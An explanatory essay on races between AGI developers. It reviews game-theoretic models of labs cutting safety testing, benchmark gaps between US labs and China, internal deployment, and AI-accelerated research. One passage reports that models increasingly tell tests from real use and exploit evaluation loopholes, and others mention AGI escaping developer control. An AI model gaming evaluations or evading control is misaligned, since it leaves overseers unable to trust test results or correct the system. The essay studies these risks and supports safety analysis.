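# Near-Ties in the Race to AGI and the Pressure to Deploy Too Early

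## What is a near-tie between AGI developers, and why is it feared?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies are trying to build it, and the governments of the United States and China may end up competing for it too. In a near-tie, the leading developers are so close that a delay for testing could change who gets there first. The fear is that developers in that position won't take the time to test.

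Suppose two laboratories each have a system that needs six more months of testing, and each believes the other is two months behind, though at most one can be right. If one laboratory runs all its tests, it would expect its rival to catch up after two months, a third of the way through the testing. If the rival then skipped its own tests, it could release immediately, four months before the careful laboratory finished.

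This pressures each laboratory in three ways, which people often conflate when they argue about racing. The laboratory may test less, by cutting the six months to two or dropping the slowest tests. It may deploy the system early, whatever state the tests are in. Or it may try to stop its rival, by sabotage or by getting a government to use force.

These can happen separately. A laboratory that moves its safety staff onto making the system more capable is testing less, even if no release is near. Another laboratory might run every planned test while the system is already in use outside its test environment, when the tests can no longer prevent much harm. Developers are mostly tempted to use force when they believe they are behind, since a leader can protect its position by finishing first.

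For companies, force would mean something like theft or hacking, but states can do more. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, and note that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They are less sure what would happen if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

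### What counts as a lead, and what counts as deployment

AGI has no single agreed definition, so two developers may disagree about who is ahead and whether the race is over. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Rendall and colleagues set the bar at most cognitive tasks and compare the AI with the most competent humans. A system could meet one definition but not the other, and a few people think AGI is already here.

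A lead is how far one developer is ahead, in months or in capability. Whether it counts as a near-tie depends on how long safety testing takes. A two-month lead is comfortable if testing takes six weeks, but it is a near-tie if testing takes six months. Testing is also getting harder. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. If developers respond with longer tests, a lead that used to be safe may stop being safe even if no one catches up.

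"Release" can also mislead, because most people take it to mean release to the public. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) uses "internal deployment" to mean making a system available only inside the organisation that built it. The system does real work there, often with fewer safeguards than the public version. Companies internally use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and an internal research system may be able to change experimental code or start training runs. According to Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), companies will deploy their most advanced systems internally before deploying them anywhere else.

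Unboxing means letting a system act outside an isolated test environment, whether for internal or public use. A laboratory could therefore keep a promise to delay public launch for six months and still have unboxed the system on the first day by using it internally.

This matters more because AI now does a good part of the work of building AI. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that this process could outrun developers' ability to understand and control their systems.

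A hypothetical example shows how using a system internally can affect a near-tie. Suppose the system in the opening case makes research 50% faster. The leader tests its copy for six months and does not use it for research during that time, so its research continues at the normal pace. The follower reaches the same point two months after the leader and immediately uses its system for research, completing six months' worth of work in the remaining four. By the end of the leader's tests, the follower has caught up, although neither laboratory has released its system to the public.

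Outsiders would probably see none of this. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment, meaning that what a company does with its best systems in private shapes what it can release later and when. Customers and independent researchers can at least examine a public product, but when a rival's best system is hidden, a laboratory has to guess how advanced the rival is and how careful it is being.

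Such guesses lead to pre-emptive deployment, in which a developer deploys earlier than it otherwise would because it fears that a rival will deploy first.

### The trap in a two-by-two table

Game theory can show why two developers who would both prefer to be careful might both end up careless. In this example, which uses invented numbers, laboratories A and B are exactly level. Being first, with no disaster, is worth 100 to a laboratory, and being second is worth nothing. Each laboratory loses 50 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. A fully tested system is safe, while a system released early has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If both make the same choice, a coin toss decides who is first, and only the first system released can do harm.

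In each cell, A's expected payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B finishes its tests | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A finishes its tests** | 50, 50 | −5, 85 |
| **A releases early** | 85, −5 | 40, 40 |

The laboratory that comes first has an expected payoff of 85, because it has a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 50. The laboratory that comes second gains nothing but shares the risk of loss, so its expected payoff is −5.

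When both laboratories are careful (the top left cell), each gets 50, but A can get 85 by releasing early. B is then left with −5 and can raise its payoff to 40 by releasing early too. Once both have released early, a laboratory that goes back to testing alone drops from 40 to −5. Early release by both is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. It is the only one in this table, and both laboratories would prefer the 50 they get when both are careful.

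The table also leaves out almost everyone who would suffer in a disaster. Economists use "externality" for harm that a decision does to people who had no part in it. Suppose a disaster would do 10,000 units of harm to the rest of the world, on the same scale. When A alone releases early, it gains 35 and does an expected 1,000 units of harm to everyone else, which its own payoff doesn't include.

The laboratories in the opening case differ slightly, because neither thinks the race is tied. Each believes it will be first if both finish their tests. It therefore values finishing at 100 and early release at only 85, so it has no reason to release early if it trusts its rival to finish too.

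Suppose the laboratory does not fully trust its rival, and let *q* be the probability that the rival will skip its tests and release first. Finishing the tests is then worth 100(1 − *q*) − 5*q*, which falls below 85 once *q* is more than one in seven. A laboratory that is ahead and prefers caution can therefore be on the point of releasing early even when it sees a six-in-seven chance that its rival will be careful. The rival has the same reason to worry, because it is making the same calculation.

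The threshold depends heavily on the prize. If second place were worth 60 instead of nothing, early release would look better only once *q* exceeded about 29%. The payoffs also assume that a laboratory knows its own chance of causing a disaster, which is optimistic.

### Where the worry comes from

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the first formal version of the argument. It models several teams that can each get ahead by skimping on safety, and works out the Nash equilibrium. It describes a process, usually called a "race to the bottom", in which each team keeps trimming its precautions a little in response to the others, possibly until the danger is very high.

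Nick Bostrom, one of the three, brought the idea to a much wider readership in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises his argument that if several projects are close to developing AI and the first to succeed will gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Bostrom recommended collaboration, preferably starting early, before anyone knows who stands to gain most from it.

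The same guide includes an objection from Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, who thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well. The model treats safety as something that slows a developer down. Brundage suggested that customers might reward careful companies, and that safety and capability might improve together for AI that works closely with people. His criticism is also fair to the table above, in which testing gives a laboratory no advantage over its rival. It is less persuasive for the last months before a release, when testing takes time that a competitor may not be spending.

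OpenAI made the best-known promise intended to escape this trap. In its Charter, the company said it was concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

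This unusual promise works poorly in a near-tie because it requires a rival that is recognisably closer to AGI. In the opening case, each laboratory thinks the other is behind, so neither would step aside even if both had signed the Charter. OpenAI would also decide whether a competitor was safety-conscious enough to deserve help.

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that do not mention stepping aside, as Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The new principles drop the specific trigger, but they may suit a close race better because no developer has to concede that a rival is ahead.

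### Three views of a close race

The view behind the 2013 report is that near-ties make developers reckless. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. Some who share the worry conclude that one side should get well ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States could give up part of a healthy lead to do extra safety work.

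Others fear a runaway winner more, and think close rivals check the power of any one developer. Altman argues that it would be much worse for a few companies to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, than for power to be spread widely among people. His remedy is to get AI to as many people as possible, which goes well beyond keeping two or three laboratories evenly matched. Rendall and colleagues raise a related concern about Aschenbrenner's plan, that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home.

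The most hopeful view is that shared danger produces restraint, because nobody wants to win a race that ends in catastrophe. This view gained some support in September 2026, when Amodei called for "pacing", or deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. Altman quickly backed him. OpenAI then said it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). Yildirim also found that many people were suspicious of the companies' motives.

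The restraint Amodei offered depended partly on other companies. In September he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, whatever its rivals did, but he left limits on the rate of progress to coordination between companies, with government support. By November, Amodei (2026) was reporting the first voluntary steps towards a broader framework in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The framework includes speed limits on AI that builds AI, and he asked for legislation to apply the framework to everyone.

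## How close are the leading developers to one another?

In September, Amodei also argued that American companies could slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects, or those projects might pull ahead. Bauschard (2026) objected in *The Race to What?* that nobody had said what the lead was in. One country could have the best model while the other had more AI in its factories or better robots. Almost all the published figures compare models' test scores, which are narrower than national power but which outsiders can measure.

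### The leading American companies

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on that scale and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch AI had OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025, about thirteen months before Astra became generally available. The best score therefore rose by a little over a point a month, so a two-point gap represents less than two months of progress. The gap could also be noise, since Epoch's range for GPT-5.2, which scored 152, ran from 149 to 157.

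Which model leads depends on the subject. Lee found Astra ahead in mathematics but three points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering, which is a large part of AI research.

The gap also changes with the choice of tests. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own set of tests, scored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within one point of Claude Fable 5. By September it had changed the set, and the same two models were three points apart. On the September version, the newer pair, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied at 53, with Meta's best model five points behind.

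Both companies have since released newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that these two lead Epoch's index, although neither met Epoch's standard for an employee when given real Epoch work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

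Models that tie on a broad average can still be far apart on a particular job. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra 4.8%.

### The United States and China

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months, but the data end in December 2025.

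In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The Decoder noted that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap, while CAISI's show a widening one. DeepSeek also has reasons to want the gap to look small.

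Part of the disagreement is about method. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that models arrive in jumps, weeks or months apart, and rarely have identical scores. An analyst who measures a Chinese model's lag from the American model with the next-higher score will therefore get a different answer from one who uses the model with the next-lower score. Fitting a smooth line through each country's releases avoids that choice, but the answer then depends on which line is fitted.

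In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which seemed to close the gap with American developers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a widely used ranking of text models. Artificial Analysis scored it within three points of Fable 5.

A week later, British and American government testers published much less flattering results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models to step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. These results were preliminary and covered only one field, and Kimi K3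 did complete the whole network attack once in ten attempts. But it also scored zero on Surge AI's tax test, so its high rankings clearly don't carry over to everything.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind closed ones. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this gives a rough estimate of how far behind China is. Together with CAISI's estimate, it suggests that China is four to eight months behind, and further behind in hacking.

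### What companies keep inside

All of these figures leave out the models that companies use privately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the best public models could do 12-hour tasks at a 50% success rate, and that METR judged internal models could probably do tasks of 16 hours or more. That difference means little, because the uncertainty on the 12-hour figure ran from 5 hours to 61. The difference is clearer at an 80% success rate, where public models managed about an hour and a half and internal ones probably 3 to 4 hours.

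Public releases can also be a misleading guide to who is ahead, because release dates don't show whether a company is slow or is holding a model back for safety. In April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was withholding a model called Mythos, which it kept from the public for more than four months, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. Transformer reported that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, or slightly worse. Anyone who compared only public models would have placed Anthropic further back than it was.

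The gap between the developers' unreleased models probably matters more now than it did in the spring. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models "far more powerful" than the public ones, and arguments over whether to stop releasing the best models at all. They didn't estimate the gap in months, and their accounts don't settle which company is ahead.

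Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. A public release takes safeguards, legal work and extra training for tasks like slide design, none of which helps a company build its next model. As AI research speeds up, diverting effort to a release sets the company back further, and revenue from today's model matters less than reaching superintelligence first. Patel bases this forecast on incentives, but Mills's account of the internal debates fits it.

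### What shrinks a lead and what widens it

A follower can learn from a leader using fewer resources than the leader needed. One method is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. This requires access to those answers, so keeping a model private makes it harder to distil. Published methods spare rivals from repeating the research. Staff who change employers bring knowledge of what failed, which companies rarely publish. A rival that stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would immediately have an equally good model, but it would still need enough chips to run that model and develop the next one.

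METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the information could speed up other developers.

Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that AI runs on, favours the leader. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, yet the American lead is only some months. Copying is one likely reason, and diminishing returns may be another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of competing laboratories, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, so ten times the compute would make research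 about three times as fast.

AI that speeds up AI research could widen a lead much faster. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

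Suppose a developer with a two-month lead doubles its pace while its rival's pace stays the same. Six months later, the leader has done twelve months' worth of work at the old pace and the rival has done six, so the lead has grown from two months to eight.

There is no good evidence yet that Anthropic is pulling away like this. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and METR thought the difference might come from how it measured Anthropic's earlier models or from how closely other companies tune theirs to benchmarks. Rivals also use AI for research. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that Astra had been "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him as saying that Astra let OpenAI bring some plans forward by six months. OpenAI lost part of that advantage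 with the release, when competitors could use Astra too.

### How months turn into capability

A lead of a few months means more when progress is accelerating. Gan's model can put rough numbers on this. It covers the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over that period. In his baseline the rate of progress is proportional to

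10^*F* × √(research compute).

The first term represents AI's help with research, which makes the work ten times as productive by the end. Compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every year. If the whole takeoff lasts 18 months, capability after *t* months is

*F*(*t*) = −log₁₀[1 − 0.9 × (2^(*t*/12) − 1) / (2^1.5 − 1)].

At month 15, *F* is only 0.49, so the leader covers the second half of the index in about three months. A rival on the same path three months behind is therefore at roughly half the leader's capability when the leader finishes. The same formula gives the rival's position for other lags.

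| Follower's lag | Follower's capability when the leader is at month 12 (leader at 0.29) | Follower's capability when the leader is at month 18 (leader at 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 months | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| 3 months | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| 7 months | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The gap between the two developers grows from 0.12 at month 12 to 0.51 at month 18, even though one stays three months behind the other.

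The late acceleration comes from Gan's assumption that research becomes ten times as productive, and he presents the numbers as an illustrative scenario. A model with half the index value isn't necessarily half as useful or half as dangerous. A follower might catch up somewhat by copying the leader, or fall further behind if the leader stopped releasing models. But Patel's point about private models also applies here, because the same gap in months becomes a larger gap in capability if progress accelerates.

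### Does "near-simultaneous" fit?

Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly tied on public benchmarks. Their best released models are less than two months apart on Epoch's index, and which company leads depends on the test. Anthropic held Mythos back for more than twice that long, so a safety delay of a length it has already accepted could change which company releases first.

The idea of a near-tie fits the United States and China less well. If every American company delayed by four months, they would lose between half and all of their lead over Chinese models, though their lead in hacking looks larger. The gap may also be wider than it appears in public data if American companies hold back more than Chinese companies do, which outsiders can't easily check.

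The published evidence can't establish even whether Anthropic or OpenAI is ahead on internal models, which will do the research if a takeoff begins. During a takeoff, two companies could reach the same milestone a month apart, close enough for each to fear that it would lose first place if it delayed at all. Yet by Gan's numbers, the second company would still be a quarter of the index behind on the day the first reached the milestone.

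## Why would a close rival make a developer take less care?

A rival that is behind can threaten the leader only if it can close the gap by skipping precautions. Armstrong and colleagues based their 2013 model, published in *AI & Society* in 2016, on this idea. Developers in their model can be any distance ahead or behind and choose how much care to take, whereas in the two-by-two table above, level laboratories either finish their tests or release early.

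### The rules of the race

The model has *n* teams. Each draws a random capability *c*, with every value from 0 to a maximum *µ* equally likely. Capability means how fast the team could build AGI if it took no precautions. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AGI first. The winner's AGI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

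A disaster leaves every team with a payoff of 0. If the AGI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity towards a rival's success. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) give the example of *e* = 0.4, where a team thinks a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster.

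Going from no precautions to full safety lowers a team's score by one point, so *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. If *µ* is 0.1, even the weakest team can overtake the strongest by giving up a tenth of full safety. If *µ* is 10, most leads are too big to overcome by cutting safety.

### How careful the leader can afford to be

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team must go below *s* − Δ to overtake it. Its AGI would then work with a probability just under *s* − Δ, and since success is worth 1, that is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore gains nothing by undercutting when

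*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead, Δ, is at least *e*.

The laboratories in the opening case each needed six months of tests. Suppose one really is two months ahead, both know it, and each month of testing adds the same amount of safety. At *e* = 1, the follower gets nothing from a rival's success, so it would accept any risk that let it win, including skipping the tests entirely. To beat such a follower, the leader can test for only two months, which gives it a third of full safety.

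At *e* = 0.5, the leader can test for four months, which gives its AGI a two-thirds chance of working. The follower could still win by testing for less than two months, but its AGI would then have less than a one-in-three chance of working. It does at least as well by letting the leader win, because it values the leader's success half as much as its own, and half of two-thirds is one-third.

In an exact tie, Δ is zero and so is the leader's safety level. Suppose two tied teams both choose a safety level of 0.9, with *e* = 1. Each wins half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.45. A team that drops to 0.89 is certain to win, which raises its expected payoff to 0.89. Its rival can respond with 0.88, and each team gains by undercutting the other until both take no precautions and expect a payoff of zero.

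In this model, zero safety means certain disaster, which is a strong assumption. If an untested system had a 90% chance of being harmless, as in the two-by-two table, the same undercutting would end at a 10% risk of disaster. The model's percentages are more useful for comparing races than for forecasting.

### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know less. If nobody knows any capability, including its own, every team chooses the same safety level and wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that trims its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*, because the team might have won anyway and its AGI is now less safe. The two balance at

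*s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it can work out that all its rivals are weaker with probability (*x*/*µ*)^(*n*−1). Weighing gain against cost in the same way gives

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1.

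A strong team can afford to be careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak one gambles.

The overall risk is an average over all the capabilities that the teams might draw. For example, take two teams with known capabilities, *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1. The probability density of a lead of Δ is (2 − Δ)/2, and the leader's AGI fails with probability 1 − Δ when the lead is below 1. The risk is therefore

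∫₀¹ (1 − Δ)(2 − Δ)/2 dΔ = 5/12, or 42%.

The table gives the risk of disaster for *µ* = 2 in each case.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Ignorance is safest because teams can't react to a close race they don't know about. But partial knowledge can be more dangerous than full knowledge. With two teams and both *µ* and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when everyone knows everything. Later work, such as *Information Hazards in AI Races*, also examines the role of information.

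Taking less care also hurts the teams. By Bova and colleagues' formula for expected payoffs, two teams with known capabilities and *e* = 1 can each expect 0.29, compared with 0.5 if both were fully safe.

Lower enmity and a higher *µ* both reduce the risk. When capabilities are either all known or all unknown, only the ratio *µ*/*e* matters, so halving enmity has the same effect as doubling *µ*. Armstrong and colleagues thought that *µ* depended mostly on the technology and that enmity was easier to change, for instance by sharing discoveries or merging projects.

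Extra teams usually raise the risk because they shrink the gap between the leader and the runner-up. With known capabilities the average lead is *µ*/(*n* + 1), so going from two teams to five halves it. But more teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and *µ* is high. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. This exception offers little reassurance about a dangerous race, because it occurs where the risk is already low.

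### Luck and second thoughts

The slide to zero safety relies on the rule that the higher score always wins, however small the difference. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, an online post, replaces this rule with odds that change smoothly. A developer should then move resources from safety to speed only if

(relative fall in its chance of being safe) ÷ (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (relative loss if the rival wins).

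Suppose two developers are level, and each one's system has a 90% chance of being safe. One developer can skip a test, which would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 51% and lower its system's chance of being safe from 90% to 89.1%. The chance of winning rises by 2% in relative terms and the chance of being safe falls by 1%, so skipping the test is in the developer's interest only if *e* is above about a half. Under the 2013 rule, the same small cut in safety would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 100%, and would be in the developer's interest at almost any level of enmity.

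Luck plays a part in real research, so the smooth version is more believable. It undermines the claim that tied developers will abandon safety altogether, but a close race can still increase the pressure. Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, points out that extra effort can matter a great deal in a close race but makes little difference to someone far ahead or far behind. He adds that this can lead people to accept more danger even when the danger is only to themselves.

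The teams in the 2013 model also choose only once, and at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that a fuller model could follow the race as it unfolds. Fudenberg and Koh build such a model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. In their model, the danger depends on how far AI capability is ahead of safety.

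One pattern of play they study almost reverses the 2013 result. Two tied firms pause if they are not too far ahead of safety research, because each can start racing again if the other does. A follower always races to catch up, while a leader races to a certain distance beyond what is safe and then waits. But tied firms keep racing if they are already too far beyond the safe level. Firms also race constantly when the risk is low enough and they meet a further condition on how they value future profits.

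Waiting can also be useful because it lets a developer learn from its rival's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release a system now or spend a period testing it. The tests are imperfect, but a release shows everyone whether that firm's system is safe. If the two systems are similar, each firm would like the other to go first.

In the model, as the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the outcome shifts from both firms releasing too early, to too few releasing, to neither releasing. In some cases a firm releases early only because it expects its rival to, which is called pre-emptive deployment. The hopeful part of the result assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent further harm. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty chatbot, but much less so for an AGI that has escaped its developer's control.

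### When the loser is dangerous too

In the 2013 model, the race ends when one developer builds AGI, so only the winner can cause a disaster. That is hard to believe in a near-tie, because the second developer may have its own AGI a month later.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models developers who all bring products to market using the same basic technology. The technology becomes catastrophic if any developer gives it too much freedom, and nobody knows how much is too much. Looser restrictions make a product more competitive. A developer that is stricter than its least careful rival loses ground without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match. All the developers end up equally reckless, and how reckless they are depends only on the one that most wants to win.

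This conclusion depends on the systems sharing one danger threshold. If each system has its own separate chance of going wrong, the second developer's caution still reduces the total risk. In a comment on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its writer notes that if the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe and the risk is high enough, each side does best to pause whatever the other does. Similar technology can therefore reduce safety. Choi and colleagues also find that premature release is more likely when the two firms' systems carry more closely related risks.

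Polborn finds that the risk of catastrophe is highest with two rivals. In his worked example, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. If a better product gives a moderate advantage, the risk in the safest equilibrium is 6.7% with two developers and 4.5% with five. If the advantage is ten times as strong by his measure, the risk is 42% with two and 32% with five. There is also always an equilibrium in which every developer is as reckless as possible.

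In Polborn's model, having more rivals makes developers take more care. A product made with slightly less care is less likely to beat four competitors than one, while a catastrophe is just as bad for the developer that causes it. Armstrong and colleagues mostly find the opposite because adding teams in their model shrinks the leader's lead, whereas Polborn's developers end up level however many there are.

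### A fragmented industry

A year later, Polborn and two co-authors reached a different conclusion about the effect of having more firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms with limited resources, so whatever a firm puts into speed it can't put into safety. In Polborn's earlier model, keeping restrictions tight doesn't directly use up any resources. In the new one, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves more of the pool to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

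A simpler contest shows how this can happen. Suppose *n* firms with equal resources each spend a share *x* on speed and the rest on safety. A firm's chance of being first is its share of all the spending on speed, and its system is safe with probability 1 − *x*. A firm gets 1 for winning safely and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium each firm spends

*x* = (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1)

on speed, which is 33% with two firms, 40% with three and 44% with five. The risk of disaster rises by the same amounts. These firms are exactly level, yet two of them still keep a safety level of two thirds. Under the 2013 scoring rule they would keep none.

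Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. With more firms than that, they expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. The researchers think this may be why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race.

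More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety also depends on the critical number of firms. In an industry with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work alongside its research, but above the critical number they make AGI more dangerous. Limiting every firm's computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few firms.

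Gan's takeoff model gives a similar but qualified answer about the number of laboratories. Adding laboratories makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same. If each new laboratory adds its own danger, laboratories may each slow down somewhat, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated. Most of these models therefore support the view that a crowded race is riskier, though Polborn's 2025 result is a good reason not to treat that as a general rule.

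### Precautions are hard to measure

All the developers in these calculations know how much safety their precautions provide. In the 2013 model with known capabilities, the follower also needs to know the leader's safety level before it can decide whether to choose a lower one.

Polborn uses a story from the Manhattan Project to show how unrealistic it is to expect precise estimates of risk. Some physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was about whether the physicists had the right model. An early hydrogen bomb later exploded with two and a half times the predicted force, because its designers had wrongly treated one ingredient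 as almost inert.

Errors of this kind can make a race more dangerous than the formulas suggest. A developer that overestimates the safety of its system will see less need for further tests, and so is more likely to finish first. The winner will therefore tend to have been too optimistic. Uncertainty about a rival's precautions adds to the problem, as it did for the laboratories in the opening case.

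### Do customers reward the careful developer?

All of these arguments for racing assume that safety reduces speed or market share, which Miles Brundage questioned. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes this assumption explicit in its model, where competing countries cut alignment work to the minimum if that work slows the growth of capability.

In a talk for the Berkman Klein Center's *Having our cake and eating it too*, Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, asked why competition doesn't ruin safety more often in other private markets. She said customers, liability law and regulation usually give companies reasons to make safe products. Those reasons can be too weak when buyers don't know how safe a product is. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) warned in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition could then lead AI companies to invest too little in safety.

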